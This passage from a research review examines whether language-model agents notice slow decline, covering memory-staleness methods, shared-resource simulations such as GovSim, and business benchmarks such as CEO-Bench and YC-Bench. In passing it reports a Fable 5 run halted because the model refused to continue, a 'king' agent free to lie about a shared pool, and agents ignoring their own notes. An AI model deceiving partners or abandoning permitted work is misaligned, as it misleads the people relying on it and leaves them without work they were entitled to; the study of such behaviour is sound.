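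As soon as new information arrives, CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own system, determines which old entries are no longer valid, including entries on related subjects. This helped most with requests that assumed an old fact was still true. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM still did much worse than Gemini.

A memory system could do well on STALE and still be bad at detecting erosion. This year's stock survey replaces last year's as a description of the present, but an agent needs both to see a trend. CUPMEM archives outdated entries instead of deleting them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, likewise mark old records as superseded but keep their text, so the agent can still retrieve them for questions about the past, though it would have to ask such a question to notice a trend.

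### Paying to check again

STALE puts the new information somewhere in the conversation, but in many jobs an agent learns that a fact has changed only if it checks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps using outdated column names in database queries because it never rechecks them. *SoK* (2026), a review of the reusable skills that agents store, finds that current systems largely lack proactive checks for this kind of change.

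Stored facts can go out of date quickly. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran weekly tests on remote servers that provide tools for agents. The share that worked fell from 72.7 percent in the first week to 52.0 percent in the twelfth, a net loss of about 3 percent a week.

An agent can't recheck everything, because each check uses time it could spend on its task. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, propose a way to decide which checks are worth making. They treat each recorded fact as either still true or not. It stops being true at a rate λ and becomes true again at a rate μ. If q is the probability that the record is now wrong, then after Δ steps without any new evidence

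$$q(t+\Delta) = q_\infty + \big(q(t) - q_\infty\big)\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q_\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

Suppose an agent has just confirmed a supplier's price, which then changes from the recorded value at a rate of 0.01 a day and returns to it at the same rate. The probability that the record is wrong rises to 9 percent after 10 days and 32 percent after 50, and levels off at 50 percent.

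The value of a check depends on this probability and on what is at stake:

$$\text{value} = \min\{\,q\,\ell,\; (1-q)\,g\,\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss from relying on a wrong record, and g is the gain the agent gives up by ignoring a correct one. If ℓ is 10 and g is 5, a check is worth 0.9 after 10 days and 3.2 after 50, but only 2.5 once the probability has levelled off. A check is worth little when the record is almost certainly right, and also when it is almost certainly wrong, since the agent can then ignore it.

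ERRAND then multiplies this value by how often the fact comes up and by how long the answer is likely to stay useful, and divides by the number of actions the check would take. It makes the check only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the checking budget is tight. The agent also learns whether a recorded fact still holds, without a separate check, whenever a task happens to use that fact.

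Wu and colleagues tested the method with a small model, Qwen3-8B, over 2,000 steps in a simulated world of sites, paths and prices. The agent started with 26 correct items of knowledge. Without any checks, it succeeded on 86 percent of the steps that relied on a stored item that was still true, and on 6 percent of those that relied on an outdated one. The table gives overall success when the agent could spend at most 12 of every 100 steps on checks.

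| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Checks at random | 60.8% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 61.4% |
| Checks whenever the budget allows | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

With no limit on checking, ERRAND used only 11 percent of its steps to check. The policy of checking whenever possible used 71 percent and still scored 4.5 points lower than ERRAND with its limit. When facts changed up to ten times as often, ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5 and 69.7 percent. With a schedule based on assumed lifetimes for each kind of fact, success fell from 68.3 to 46.7 percent when the real rates of change no longer matched the assumptions.

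The method depends on good estimates of how likely each fact is to have changed. Using uncalibrated probabilities lowered performance by 13 points, more than removing any other component did. In an unfamiliar fishery or business, an agent may not know how likely facts are to change. Wu and colleagues also tested the method only on knowledge given to the agent, not on notes it had written itself.

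The formula fits slow erosion poorly because a shrinking fish stock has no single moment at which the record becomes false. Suppose the recorded stock is 60 units, surveys have a standard error of 6, and the agent accepts the record if a new survey is within two standard errors of it. In year 10 of the earlier decline, when 53 units remain, the agent would accept the record about four times in five. If it then replaced 60 with the new reading, it would compare later surveys with that reading instead. ERRAND keeps earlier versions of a record, so the old value would still be available, but the method doesn't include a test for a trend across versions.

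An agent that finds one record wrong must also decide whether to doubt the others. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, point out that a user who has moved to another city probably has a new commute but the same allergies. Their method normally treats only the record that failed as unreliable, but switches to judging all records together when that has worked better recently. When the two approaches would act differently, the method was 5.2 to 7.3 points more accurate than the better of them used alone. Erosion often affects several quantities at once, so the method could help a fishing agent whose records of fish size and catch per day are both out of date. But it learns from errors that a stored fact has caused, and a slow decline may cause no such errors for years.

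### Speed of change in tests of language-model agents

Many tests from 2026 change an agent's surroundings without telling it, usually all at once. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) alters database records halfway through a series of six episodes. *GLOVE* (2026) changes the colour that counts as "warm" from yellow to red in a shopping task. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changes which of several interchangeable tools are reliable. In that test, some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices.

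*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) varied how often changes happen, as Wu and colleagues did, and also varied the size of the task and other conditions. Near certain combinations of these conditions, making the task slightly harder caused success to collapse, and the agents lost track of the state of the world before they began to choose invalid actions. But a fact that flips often is different from a quantity that declines slowly, because each flip is complete in one step and a single accurate check reveals it.

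*PreCoMem* (2026) comes closer with DiMoBench, a test in which a user's attitude gradually drifts and reverses amid irrelevant chatter. After the reversal, accuracy settled at 84 percent for the PreCoMem memory system, 78 to 80 percent for three others and 54 percent for Mem0. These figures don't measure how the speed of drift affects accuracy. Hong varied the speed of a gradual change, but the agents were simulated robots with no language model.

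No published test appears to do the same for language-model agents. A test could give an agent readings that fall by the same total amount over 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, and record how far they have fallen when the agent first reports a decline. An agent with a fixed baseline and a good detector should report slower declines after a smaller loss, as the earlier delay formula predicts. If it reports slower declines after a larger loss, its baseline is probably moving with the readings.

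## Experiments with shared renewable resources

The experiments that come closest to testing whether AI agents can detect slow erosion have several language-model agents share a commons, a resource that each user's withdrawals reduce for the others. The agents often destroy the resource. But in most of these experiments they learn every round how much of it is left, so a collapse is usually better evidence of how they weigh the future or coordinate than of what they can detect.

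### GovSim

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one language model fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The program then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If h is the stock and C the total catch, then

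$$h_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\; 2(h_t - C_t)\big)$$

Five agents fish from a shared lake. Their instructions explain the rules, and they know how many tons of fish are in the lake. Starting from a full lake, they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the run ends. Otherwise the run lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep grazing on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

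A stock that can double in a month is hardly a slow variable. If the agents took 51 tons a month, 2 percent too much, the monthly stock would be 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, and the lake would be empty in the sixth month. An excess of 5 percent took 46 years to empty the earlier fishery.

GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in about 7 percent. The other eight models in the main comparison never kept it going for the full year, and four of them took everything in the first month of every run. Those four models' results can't be failures to detect a decline, because none had begun when the agents chose how much to take.

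Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of greedy catches on the group. They tested this with a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) shows that the prompt warns each agent that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Agents that received it sustained the resource significantly longer. The prompt gave them no new data about the lake, but it did the calculation for them and gave all five the same number to settle on, so the improvement doesn't show whether they had been missing the calculation or a shared number.

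Coordination clearly affects how well agents manage a shared resource. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) changed only the lines describing how the agents regard one another. Friendly or trusting relations generally led to better results than hostile ones, although all the agents had the same information about the lake.

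### Newer models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran a similar game with four agents and a shared pool of 120 dollars that doubles after each round. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. Only o4-mini often failed, sustaining the pool in 40 percent of runs.

Better models are only part of the explanation, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Borah's payoffs also differ from GovSim's. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. Because the remaining pool counts toward each agent's score, it is less of a separate condition that the agent's goal depends on, and even a short-sighted agent has a reason to take less.

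Borah then made one agent a "king", which chose last, saw what the others took and could take everything that remained. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100 percent to zero, and the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o still survived every time. Poor detection cannot explain GPT-5's collapse, because it had already managed the pool successfully and had more information as king.

In another version, the king also announced the size of the pool and was free to lie. The other agents saw only the announcement, so they could not reliably tell whether the pool was shrinking. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 100 to 60 percent and o3's from 40 to 20 percent. With five runs per model, that is a difference of two runs for GPT-4o and one for o3. However, this version lets the king distort the data that would show a decline, while most of these experiments leave that data intact.

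### Collapse in a single round

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) made GovSim harder by removing the discussions and the universalisation prompt. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B saw the current stock and every agent's past harvests. The table shows the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource survived for each way of prompting the agents to reason.

| Method | Fishery | Pasture | River |
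|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the situation, then act | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict the other agents, then respond | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reject choices based on arbitrary conventions | 84.2% | 49.7% | 43.7% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

In Theory of Scene, each agent first writes down whether the agents' roles already divide the work and whether the task requires them to act together, split something up or take turns. It then works out a division for the whole team and takes its own part. In GovSim, where half the stock can be harvested sustainably, each agent divides that half by the number of agents.

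The other methods failed for reasons already visible in the first round. Agents that only reasoned about the situation often worked out correctly that half the stock would grow back, but each then asked for that entire half, which would have been right for a lone fisher. Agents that predicted the others' behavior expected heavy harvesting and tried to take fish before the others did. Both groups had the right data but made the wrong decision from it.

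Yuan and colleagues also ran the game for 120 rounds. In the fishery, agents using Theory of Scene kept the stock at capacity until the final rounds and then used it up, which is the best plan when players know which round is last. But half of the pasture runs had collapsed by round 12, and half of the river runs by round 28.

Before those collapses, the agents harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount round after round. Then they took nearly everything in a single round, because they divided the whole stock by the number of agents instead of dividing the sustainable half. Monitoring for a gradual decline would have shown a steady level until the resource was gone.

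If the risk was the same in every round, it was about 6 percent a round on the pasture and 2.4 percent on the river. Although the agents could not communicate, their mistakes were probably not independent, because for all five to make the same mistake by chance in 2.4 percent of rounds, each would have to make it in nearly half of all rounds. Identical models reading the same text probably tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more copies would provide little protection.

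### A shrinking lake and a hidden stock

In standard GovSim, the lake's capacity never changes. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), it declines. Five agents each need 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that runs out of savings drops out permanently. Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each. The paper mainly studies what happens when agents write their own rules, but the runs without such rules show the effect of declining capacity.

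| Final capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Catch the five agents need | Runs lasting 12 rounds with nobody starved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no decline) | 50 | 35 | 52.5% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% |

Even a group that noticed the decline immediately would have struggled, so the drop from 52.5 to 5 percent is not clear evidence that the agents failed to notice it. With a final capacity of 65, the average supply over the game exactly equals what the agents need, so they have to save early surpluses and waste nothing. With a final capacity of 56, fishing alone cannot feed all five agents. To test detection separately, an experimenter could ask the agents to estimate the lake's capacity every round, or compare the declining lake with one that is equally poor from the start.

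In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether it helps agents to see how much of the resource is left. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents built industry, attacked one another and used up a shared biosphere over as many as 40 rounds. The instructions falsely said that the agents could restore the biosphere. In some runs, the prompt also gave the exact amount left.

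When the biosphere started at 10,000 units, agents that could see how much remained preserved 57 percent of it, compared with 73 percent for those that couldn't. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents became less cautious once they knew that plenty remained. When the biosphere started at 2,000 units, agents exhausted it in every run, whether or not they could see how much remained. There were only five runs per condition, but the results suggest that better monitoring does not always lead to more restraint.

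### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) includes a variable that changes more slowly than the stock. Four copies of one model each run a household that needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a night. Each household generates a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, which it can store in its own battery. It can cover the missing 2.75 kWh by drawing on a shared reserve, buying expensive electricity from the grid, or cutting up to 3 kWh of flexible demand.

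The reserve starts at 30 kWh, half its capacity, and refills like a fish stock, fastest when half full:

$$\text{inflow} = r\,S\left(1 - \frac{S}{60H}\right)$$

S is the energy in the reserve, r is the regeneration rate and H is the reserve's health, which starts at 1. The reserve's capacity is 60H. Heavy use and deep discharge lower H, while light use lets it recover. The researchers kept the households' combined shortfall at 11 kWh a night and changed only r, so that the shortfall equaled 80, 100, 110 or 120 percent of the greatest possible inflow.

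Each condition ran ten times for 24 rounds with each of three models. The reserve gap in the next table is the average shortfall below the most productive level, as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve was never below that level at the end of a night. The last two columns show calculated results for self-interested users who choose their best fixed plan, given a per-round discount factor.

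| Demand as a share of peak inflow | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Optimisers, discount factor 0.90 | Optimisers, discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

When demand was 110 percent of peak inflow, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model. At 120 percent, this happened between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs eventually emptied the reserve. The reserve lost 5 to 7 kWh of its capacity, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 kWh when demand equalled peak inflow. More than 93 percent of the grid electricity was bought in the second half of the run.

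The collapse was avoidable, since patient optimisers preserved the reserve even though each cared only about its own household. Impatient ones drained it, but a planner acting for all four households preserved it with either the patient or the impatient discount factor. The models' results were closest to those of self-interested optimisers with discount factors of about 0.90 to 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stress that this comparison describes the outcome and doesn't measure how much the models valued the future. Poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern.

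### What the households could see

Each round, the prompt gave every agent:

- the round number and its own surplus, demand and battery charge
- the energy in the reserve and the reserve's health
- the reserve's original and current capacity
- the expected inflow

It also explained that heavy use lowers future capacity for everyone. The agents did not see the reserve's most productive level, the other households' choices, the length of the run or any record of earlier rounds.

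Without this record, an agent could not see that the reserve had been falling. It could compare the current capacity with the original one, but it had no such baseline for the energy level. It could still foresee the problem. In the scarcest condition, the prompt showed an expected inflow of about 9.2 kWh at the start. An agent that assumed the other three had the same shortfall of 2.75 kWh could calculate that together they would need 11 kWh a night, more than the expected inflow.

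The results suggest that the reserve's level had little effect on Grok's requests until very late. Under the study's equations, four agents that always request their full shortfall would push the reserve below its most productive level in round 5, empty it in round 14 and produce a gap of about 0.58. Grok's gap was 0.576, and its reserve ran out in round 14 on average. Always requesting the full shortfall produces no gap when demand is at or below peak inflow, so the zeros in the table's first two rows are not evidence that Grok limited its requests to protect the reserve.

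Grok's agents did respond once the reserve was empty. If they had kept demanding full service, they would have bought about 110 kWh from the grid. They bought only 28, so they must have covered most of the shortage by switching off flexible demand. By then, avoiding grid purchases meant switching off more than 90 percent of that demand, whereas switching off about a fifth from the start would have preserved the reserve.

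This is mainly a failure to infer what the figures implied, or to act on them in time. Each agent gave a short reason for every choice, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't use these reasons to check whether the agents had recognised the problem. Asking for more reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't significantly change GPT's or Grok's. The study used cheaper versions of GPT and Gemini, so its results may be weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

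### People and models picking apples

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in a game set in an orchard of six trees. The more apples a tree had, the faster they grew back, but a tree that lost its last apple disappeared for good. Players saw only the area around them. One computer-controlled player picked apples unsustainably throughout, and the researchers also removed apples at random one to three times per game.

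The researchers scored each group against a common baseline on how well it kept up the number of apples and trees, shared the apples fairly and kept everyone supplied. Groups of people scored higher than groups of GPT-4 agents, whether or not the players could communicate. Messages made little difference to people but helped the models considerably. The models typically exhausted the orchard by the end of the game, whereas people did not, even in games four times as long with slower regrowth, where they kept about 60 percent of the trees.

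The most important decision is whether to take the last apple on a tree. A player standing at the tree can see that only one is left, even though the restricted view makes it hard to know how many apples remain overall. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think the gap arose because people left the last apple while the models tended to take it. If so, the models failed to act on information directly available to them. The shocks were sudden, so the experiment didn't test whether either group could recognise a slow decline. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and it received a text description of the orchard while people saw the game itself.

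### People managing a stock alone

People manage resources worse when the right choice is harder to see. The system dynamics researcher Erling Moxnes ran experiments in which each person had sole control of a resource, so competition could not explain any overuse. In a study published in 1998, 83 people, most of them professionals from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock. On average, they built fleets about 60 percent larger than optimal and reduced the stock to about 15 percent below its best level.

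Moxnes published a simpler experiment in 2004. Players set the size of a reindeer herd each year on land where earlier grazing had depleted the lichen. They had to cut the herd sharply so that the lichen could recover, then let the herd grow again. Many kept too many animals even though they had information about the lichen and nobody else used the land. Moxnes concluded that they misunderstood how a stock responds to its inflows and outflows. They treated the amount of lichen as a direct response to the current size of the herd, when it depends on whether grazing exceeds growth year after year.

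The earlier fishery shows how this misunderstanding can mislead a manager. Suppose an agent realises the stock is in trouble when 20 units remain, and starts cutting its catch of 10.5 units by half a unit every year.

| Year | Stock at start | Growth | Catch | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 9.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 9.0 | −4.7 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 8.5 | −5.6 |
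| 5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | Stock runs out |

The agent catches less every year, but each catch is still larger than that year's growth, and the stock falls faster every year. A single cut to 6.4 in the first year would have stopped the decline. From its own record, the agent could easily conclude that catching less doesn't help. It has data and correctly believes that the stock is falling, but it misjudges how its own catch affects the stock.

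Giving one language model sole use of a simulated lake would show whether it makes the same mistake. It would also separate errors about the resource from errors about other agents, which are mixed together in GovSim.

### Harvest rules with a safety margin

An agent can protect a stock without detecting a decline early if it follows a rule that leaves room for error. One such rule is to catch a fixed fraction of whatever stock is present. In the earlier fishery, taking a fifth of the stock each year gives the maximum sustainable yield of 10 units. If the agent lowers that fraction by a margin m, so that it takes 0.2(1 − m) of the stock, the stock and the catch settle at

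$$S = 50\,(1+m), \qquad \text{catch} = 10\,(1-m^2)$$

Keeping the stock at 60 instead of 50, a margin of 20 percent, reduces the catch by only 4 percent because growth changes little near its peak.

A fixed catch of 9.6 units gives the same yield as taking a fixed fraction of the stock, but it destroys a stock that falls below 40. Under the fixed fraction, the catch shrinks with the stock, so the stock recovers from any level above zero.

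The rule also tolerates a slow decline in the waters. Suppose pollution gradually lowers the stock's maximum growth rate from 0.4 to 0.3 a year. The largest sustainable catch is now 7.5, and an agent that keeps taking 9.6 will eventually empty the waters. An agent that takes 16 percent of the stock ends up with a stock of about 47 and a catch just under 7.5, even if it never notices the pollution. The rule fails only if the maximum growth rate falls below 0.16. The rule uses only the present stock, so the agent doesn't need to remember how large the stock used to be.

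A safety margin reduces the catch more in GovSim, where the yield doesn't level off near its maximum. Taking 40 percent of the lake instead of half reduces the yield by a fifth, but it lets the lake recover from mistakes. If the agents take 60 tons from a full lake once, the stock regrows to only 80 tons. A group that then returns to a fixed catch of 50 tons a month empties the lake within three more months. A group that takes half each month keeps the stock at 80 tons, and a group that takes 40 percent has a full lake again after two months. A margin would not have helped with the collapses that Yuan and colleagues observed, because those agents stopped following their own rule.

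A good rule may need little monitoring. The planner that preserved the energy reserve used fixed fractions for what each household contributes, requests and switches off, so it never adjusted to the reserve's level. Calculating those fractions did require knowing how the reserve refills. The people in the orchard may have followed an even simpler rule of leaving the last apple on each tree, which requires no forecast or count of the other trees.

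These rules work only if someone has identified the right stock and measured it without a large bias. If a survey reports two and a half times the true number of fish, an agent that means to take 16 percent takes 40 percent, which is enough to drive the stock to extinction. Fishing for a fixed number of days avoids the need for a survey, but the margin can then erode. If better gear raises the catch from a day's fishing by 2 percent a year at any given stock size, then after 20 years the stock would be about a quarter smaller than at the start, while the catch per day would be about a tenth higher.

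## Reputation and customer demand in simulated businesses

In most of the commons experiments, the agents could read the size of the stock from their prompt every round. A business has no such figure for its customers' goodwill. Customers often keep paying for a while as they grow dissatisfied, so sales can stay steady for months while goodwill falls. Simulated businesses are therefore the closest long-running tests of whether agents detect slow erosion. The agent is scored on money, which depends on what customers think of the company, and it has to infer their opinion from sales, complaints and cancellations.

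### A company that can't see its customers' satisfaction

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives language-model agents a fictional software company to run for 500 simulated days. The company sells monthly subscriptions and starts with a million dollars and no customers. The score is the cash left at the end, and a run stops early if cash falls below zero. Each week, the agent writes code to set prices, buy advertising, fund development and customer support, and search a database of 19 tables. It can also read a simulated social media feed.

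The simulator updates each customer's satisfaction S every day:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,(Q_t - Q^{\text{req}}_t)$$

Q is the quality the customer experiences, which depends on development spending, overloaded servers, unanswered support requests and advertisements inside the product. Q^req is the lowest quality the customer will accept at the current price. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satisfaction changes. The agent sees neither satisfaction nor Q^req.

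The quality customers require changes during the run because competitors improve their products, which raises expectations, and because the preferences of the 26 customer groups drift at different rates. An agent that stops improving a good product can therefore end up with dissatisfied customers. Chen and colleagues publish the form of this drift but not its speed, so readers can't calculate how long a good statistical detector would need to detect it.

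Customers reconsider their subscription only when the monthly bill arrives, and they leave if no plan meets their requirement. To see how this hides a decline, suppose quality exceeds customers' requirements by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point across customers, and this margin shrinks by 0.25 points a month for every customer.

| Month | Average margin of the original customers | Remaining customers who cancel that month | Original customers left |
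|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – | 100% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.8% | 93% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 8.1% | 77% |
| 12 | 0 | 16.5% | 50% |

Half the margin disappears in the first six months, but only 7 percent of customers leave. In the simulator, some customers also cancel for reasons unrelated to the product. If 3 percent did so each month, that rate would vary by chance by about half a percentage point at a company with 1,000 customers. A CUSUM detector that allowed one false alarm every 100 months would still detect the rise in cancellations after about five months, when the company has lost only about 4 percent of its customers to dissatisfaction.

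Reputation can be an even later sign. Satisfied customers raise the company's reputation a little every day, dissatisfied ones lower it, and cancellations damage it further. New customers arrive in proportion to reputation. Because reputation accumulates satisfaction over time, it keeps rising, only more slowly, while satisfaction is falling but still positive. An agent that waits for reputation to drop will react late.

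At the start of each simulated week, the program clears the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The database keeps every past subscription, payment and support ticket, so an agent that checks it can establish a baseline without relying on its notes.

### A fixed program that beat every model

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. The table gives selected results.

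| Manager | Runs that went bankrupt | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Fixed-rule program | – | $15.76 million |

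Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Five others ended their best runs with between $38,000 and $71,000, and four went bankrupt in every run. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that about $2.2 billion was attainable.

The ranking is fragile because each model had only three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to first place in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) posted an earlier set of *CEO-Bench* results in June, in which GPT-5.5 also finished above its starting balance. In that set, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and some requests in its other two runs went to Opus 4.8. Scores also change quickly between releases. Opus 4.7 ended its best run with $71,000 and Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million, so models newer than those in the table may do considerably better.

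The fixed-rule program does not estimate satisfaction, read social media or do market research. It sets its prices once and focuses on one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts server capacity based on recent use, and support spending based on the number of customers. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops most optional spending.

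The comparison favours the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions after running them all in the same simulated world, and it was given the best advertising channel for its customers, which the agents had to discover. Even so, like the fishing fleet with constant effort, the program protected the condition it depended on without measuring it, by spending steadily on quality. Its focus on one customer group also helped, because competitors in the simulation copy improvements for a particular group more slowly than general ones. Fable 5 directed 88 percent of its development money to particular groups, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.8 and 11 percent for Grok 4.20.

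Chen and colleagues also varied the competitors, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Normally, a competitor can raise customers' expectations by 20 to 50 percent of the quality the agent has added. Weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing them made it much easier. This confirms that rising expectations cause much of the damage. But a company without competitors has both less decline to notice and less need to spend on quality. An experimenter could separate these two effects by keeping the competitors and telling some of the agents whenever a competitor makes a move. If those agents did no better than the others, a failure to notice the moves would not explain their poor results.

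Slow erosion can't explain all of the failures. No model finished above its starting cash in a 50-day version of the simulation, which left little time for customers' preferences to drift. These results may be partly due to investments in the simulation paying back late. Fable 5's best full-length run, for example, was down to about $626,000 on day 30.

### Forecasting who will cancel

The strongest agents wrote code to estimate what they couldn't see. On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers by plan and by how early they had joined, and counted how many in each group had just renewed.

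| Customers due to renew that week | Number | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Early joiners, plan A | 3,301 | 71.3% |
| Early joiners, plan B | 680 | 2.9% |
| Later joiners, plan A | 10,613 | 100% |
| Later joiners, plan B | 1,405 | 48.1% |

The program applied these rates to the customers due the following week and forecast about $142,000 in subscription revenue, or about $90,000 in a bad case. This is a sensible way to infer loyalty from behaviour, and it shows that the losses were concentrated in one plan. But the collapse was already under way. About 85 percent of the customers due that week had cancelled, which an agent could notice without a sensitive detector.

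Fable 5's code from day 469 is closer to monitoring. It projected cash week by week to the end of the run, using retention rates measured the week before. The central forecast used a renewal rate of 85 percent. The code also modeled a sudden drop to 40 percent, with a plan for cutting costs if that happened, and a gradual slide from 88 to 76 percent. So the agent had considered a slow decline and worked out what it would cost. The forecast put final cash at $12.60 million and the run ended with $12.63 million, but this is weak evidence of the agent's foresight, since $12.59 million was already in the bank.

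Every agent also had to forecast its own cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were much more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. Most slow changes have not had time to matter by then, so the result shows that these two models had a better grasp of how the business works but doesn't test whether they can detect gradual decline.

### Rich, with no customers

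Two of the three most successful runs ended with no customers. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early and lost all of it around the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol's customer numbers fell gradually to zero by day 420. The final balances don't show whether these agents chose to wind the business down or did not notice that it was failing.

Winding down a business can be rational near the end of the simulation, because reputation is worth nothing after day 500. Fable 5 kept customers into the final week, but its code was set to cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol lost its last customers when fewer than three monthly bills remained and finished with $11.31 million, which fits a deliberate wind-down reasonably well.

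The case for Opus 4.8 is weaker. Its notes describe a switch to "harvesting," or collecting revenue while investing less, but it switched with a large part of the run left and finished with about a fifth as much money as Fable 5. The code from day 231 also shows that the agent noticed the loss. Most likely, Opus 4.8 saw its customers leaving and decided not to pay to win them back. It might well have described the decline as a harvest after failing to prevent it.

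If the agent cut development spending while cancellation rates were still normal, the decline was part of its plan, but if cancellations rose first, it was harvesting in response to a loss already in progress. Chen and colleagues have released the record of every action in every run, so other researchers can check which came first.

### Client trust in YC-Bench

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also has agents run a startup, this time for one simulated year with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. Completing work for a client builds that client's trust, which can halve the work that later jobs require, but it slightly erodes the trust of every other client. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount, and the agent almost always misses the deadline.

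The agent can look up each client's trust level at any time, so detecting its erosion takes no inference. Letting trust erode isn't always a mistake, since the best agents concentrated on one or two clients early and let the others' trust decline. The agent must, however, infer which clients are dishonest from its record of past successes and failures. Its conversation history goes back only 20 turns, but it can keep permanent notes.

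Only three of 12 models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) finished with more than a million dollars on average. Seven ended with less money than they started with. Using the notes was the strongest predictor of success, and failing to identify dishonest clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies. In two-thirds of the runs, the models never wrote anything in their notes about avoiding a client.

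The notes show that agents fail at different points between noticing a problem and dealing with it:

- Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run, repeated the same four commands every turn, and accepted 12 jobs from dishonest clients, all of which failed.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four jobs on the next turn.
- Grok 4.20 recorded that it had one month of money left and named a client to avoid. With six days of money left, it took a job from another client whose jobs had never succeeded. He and colleagues call this "aware inaction".
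- Opus 4.6 identified dishonest clients by about turn 25 and mostly avoided them, but in one run it took a job months later from a client on its own blacklist.

More history would not necessarily have helped. When the researchers extended the history beyond 20 turns for four models, three did best at 30 turns and one at 20, and all four got worse with longer histories.

### Store ratings and delayed complaints

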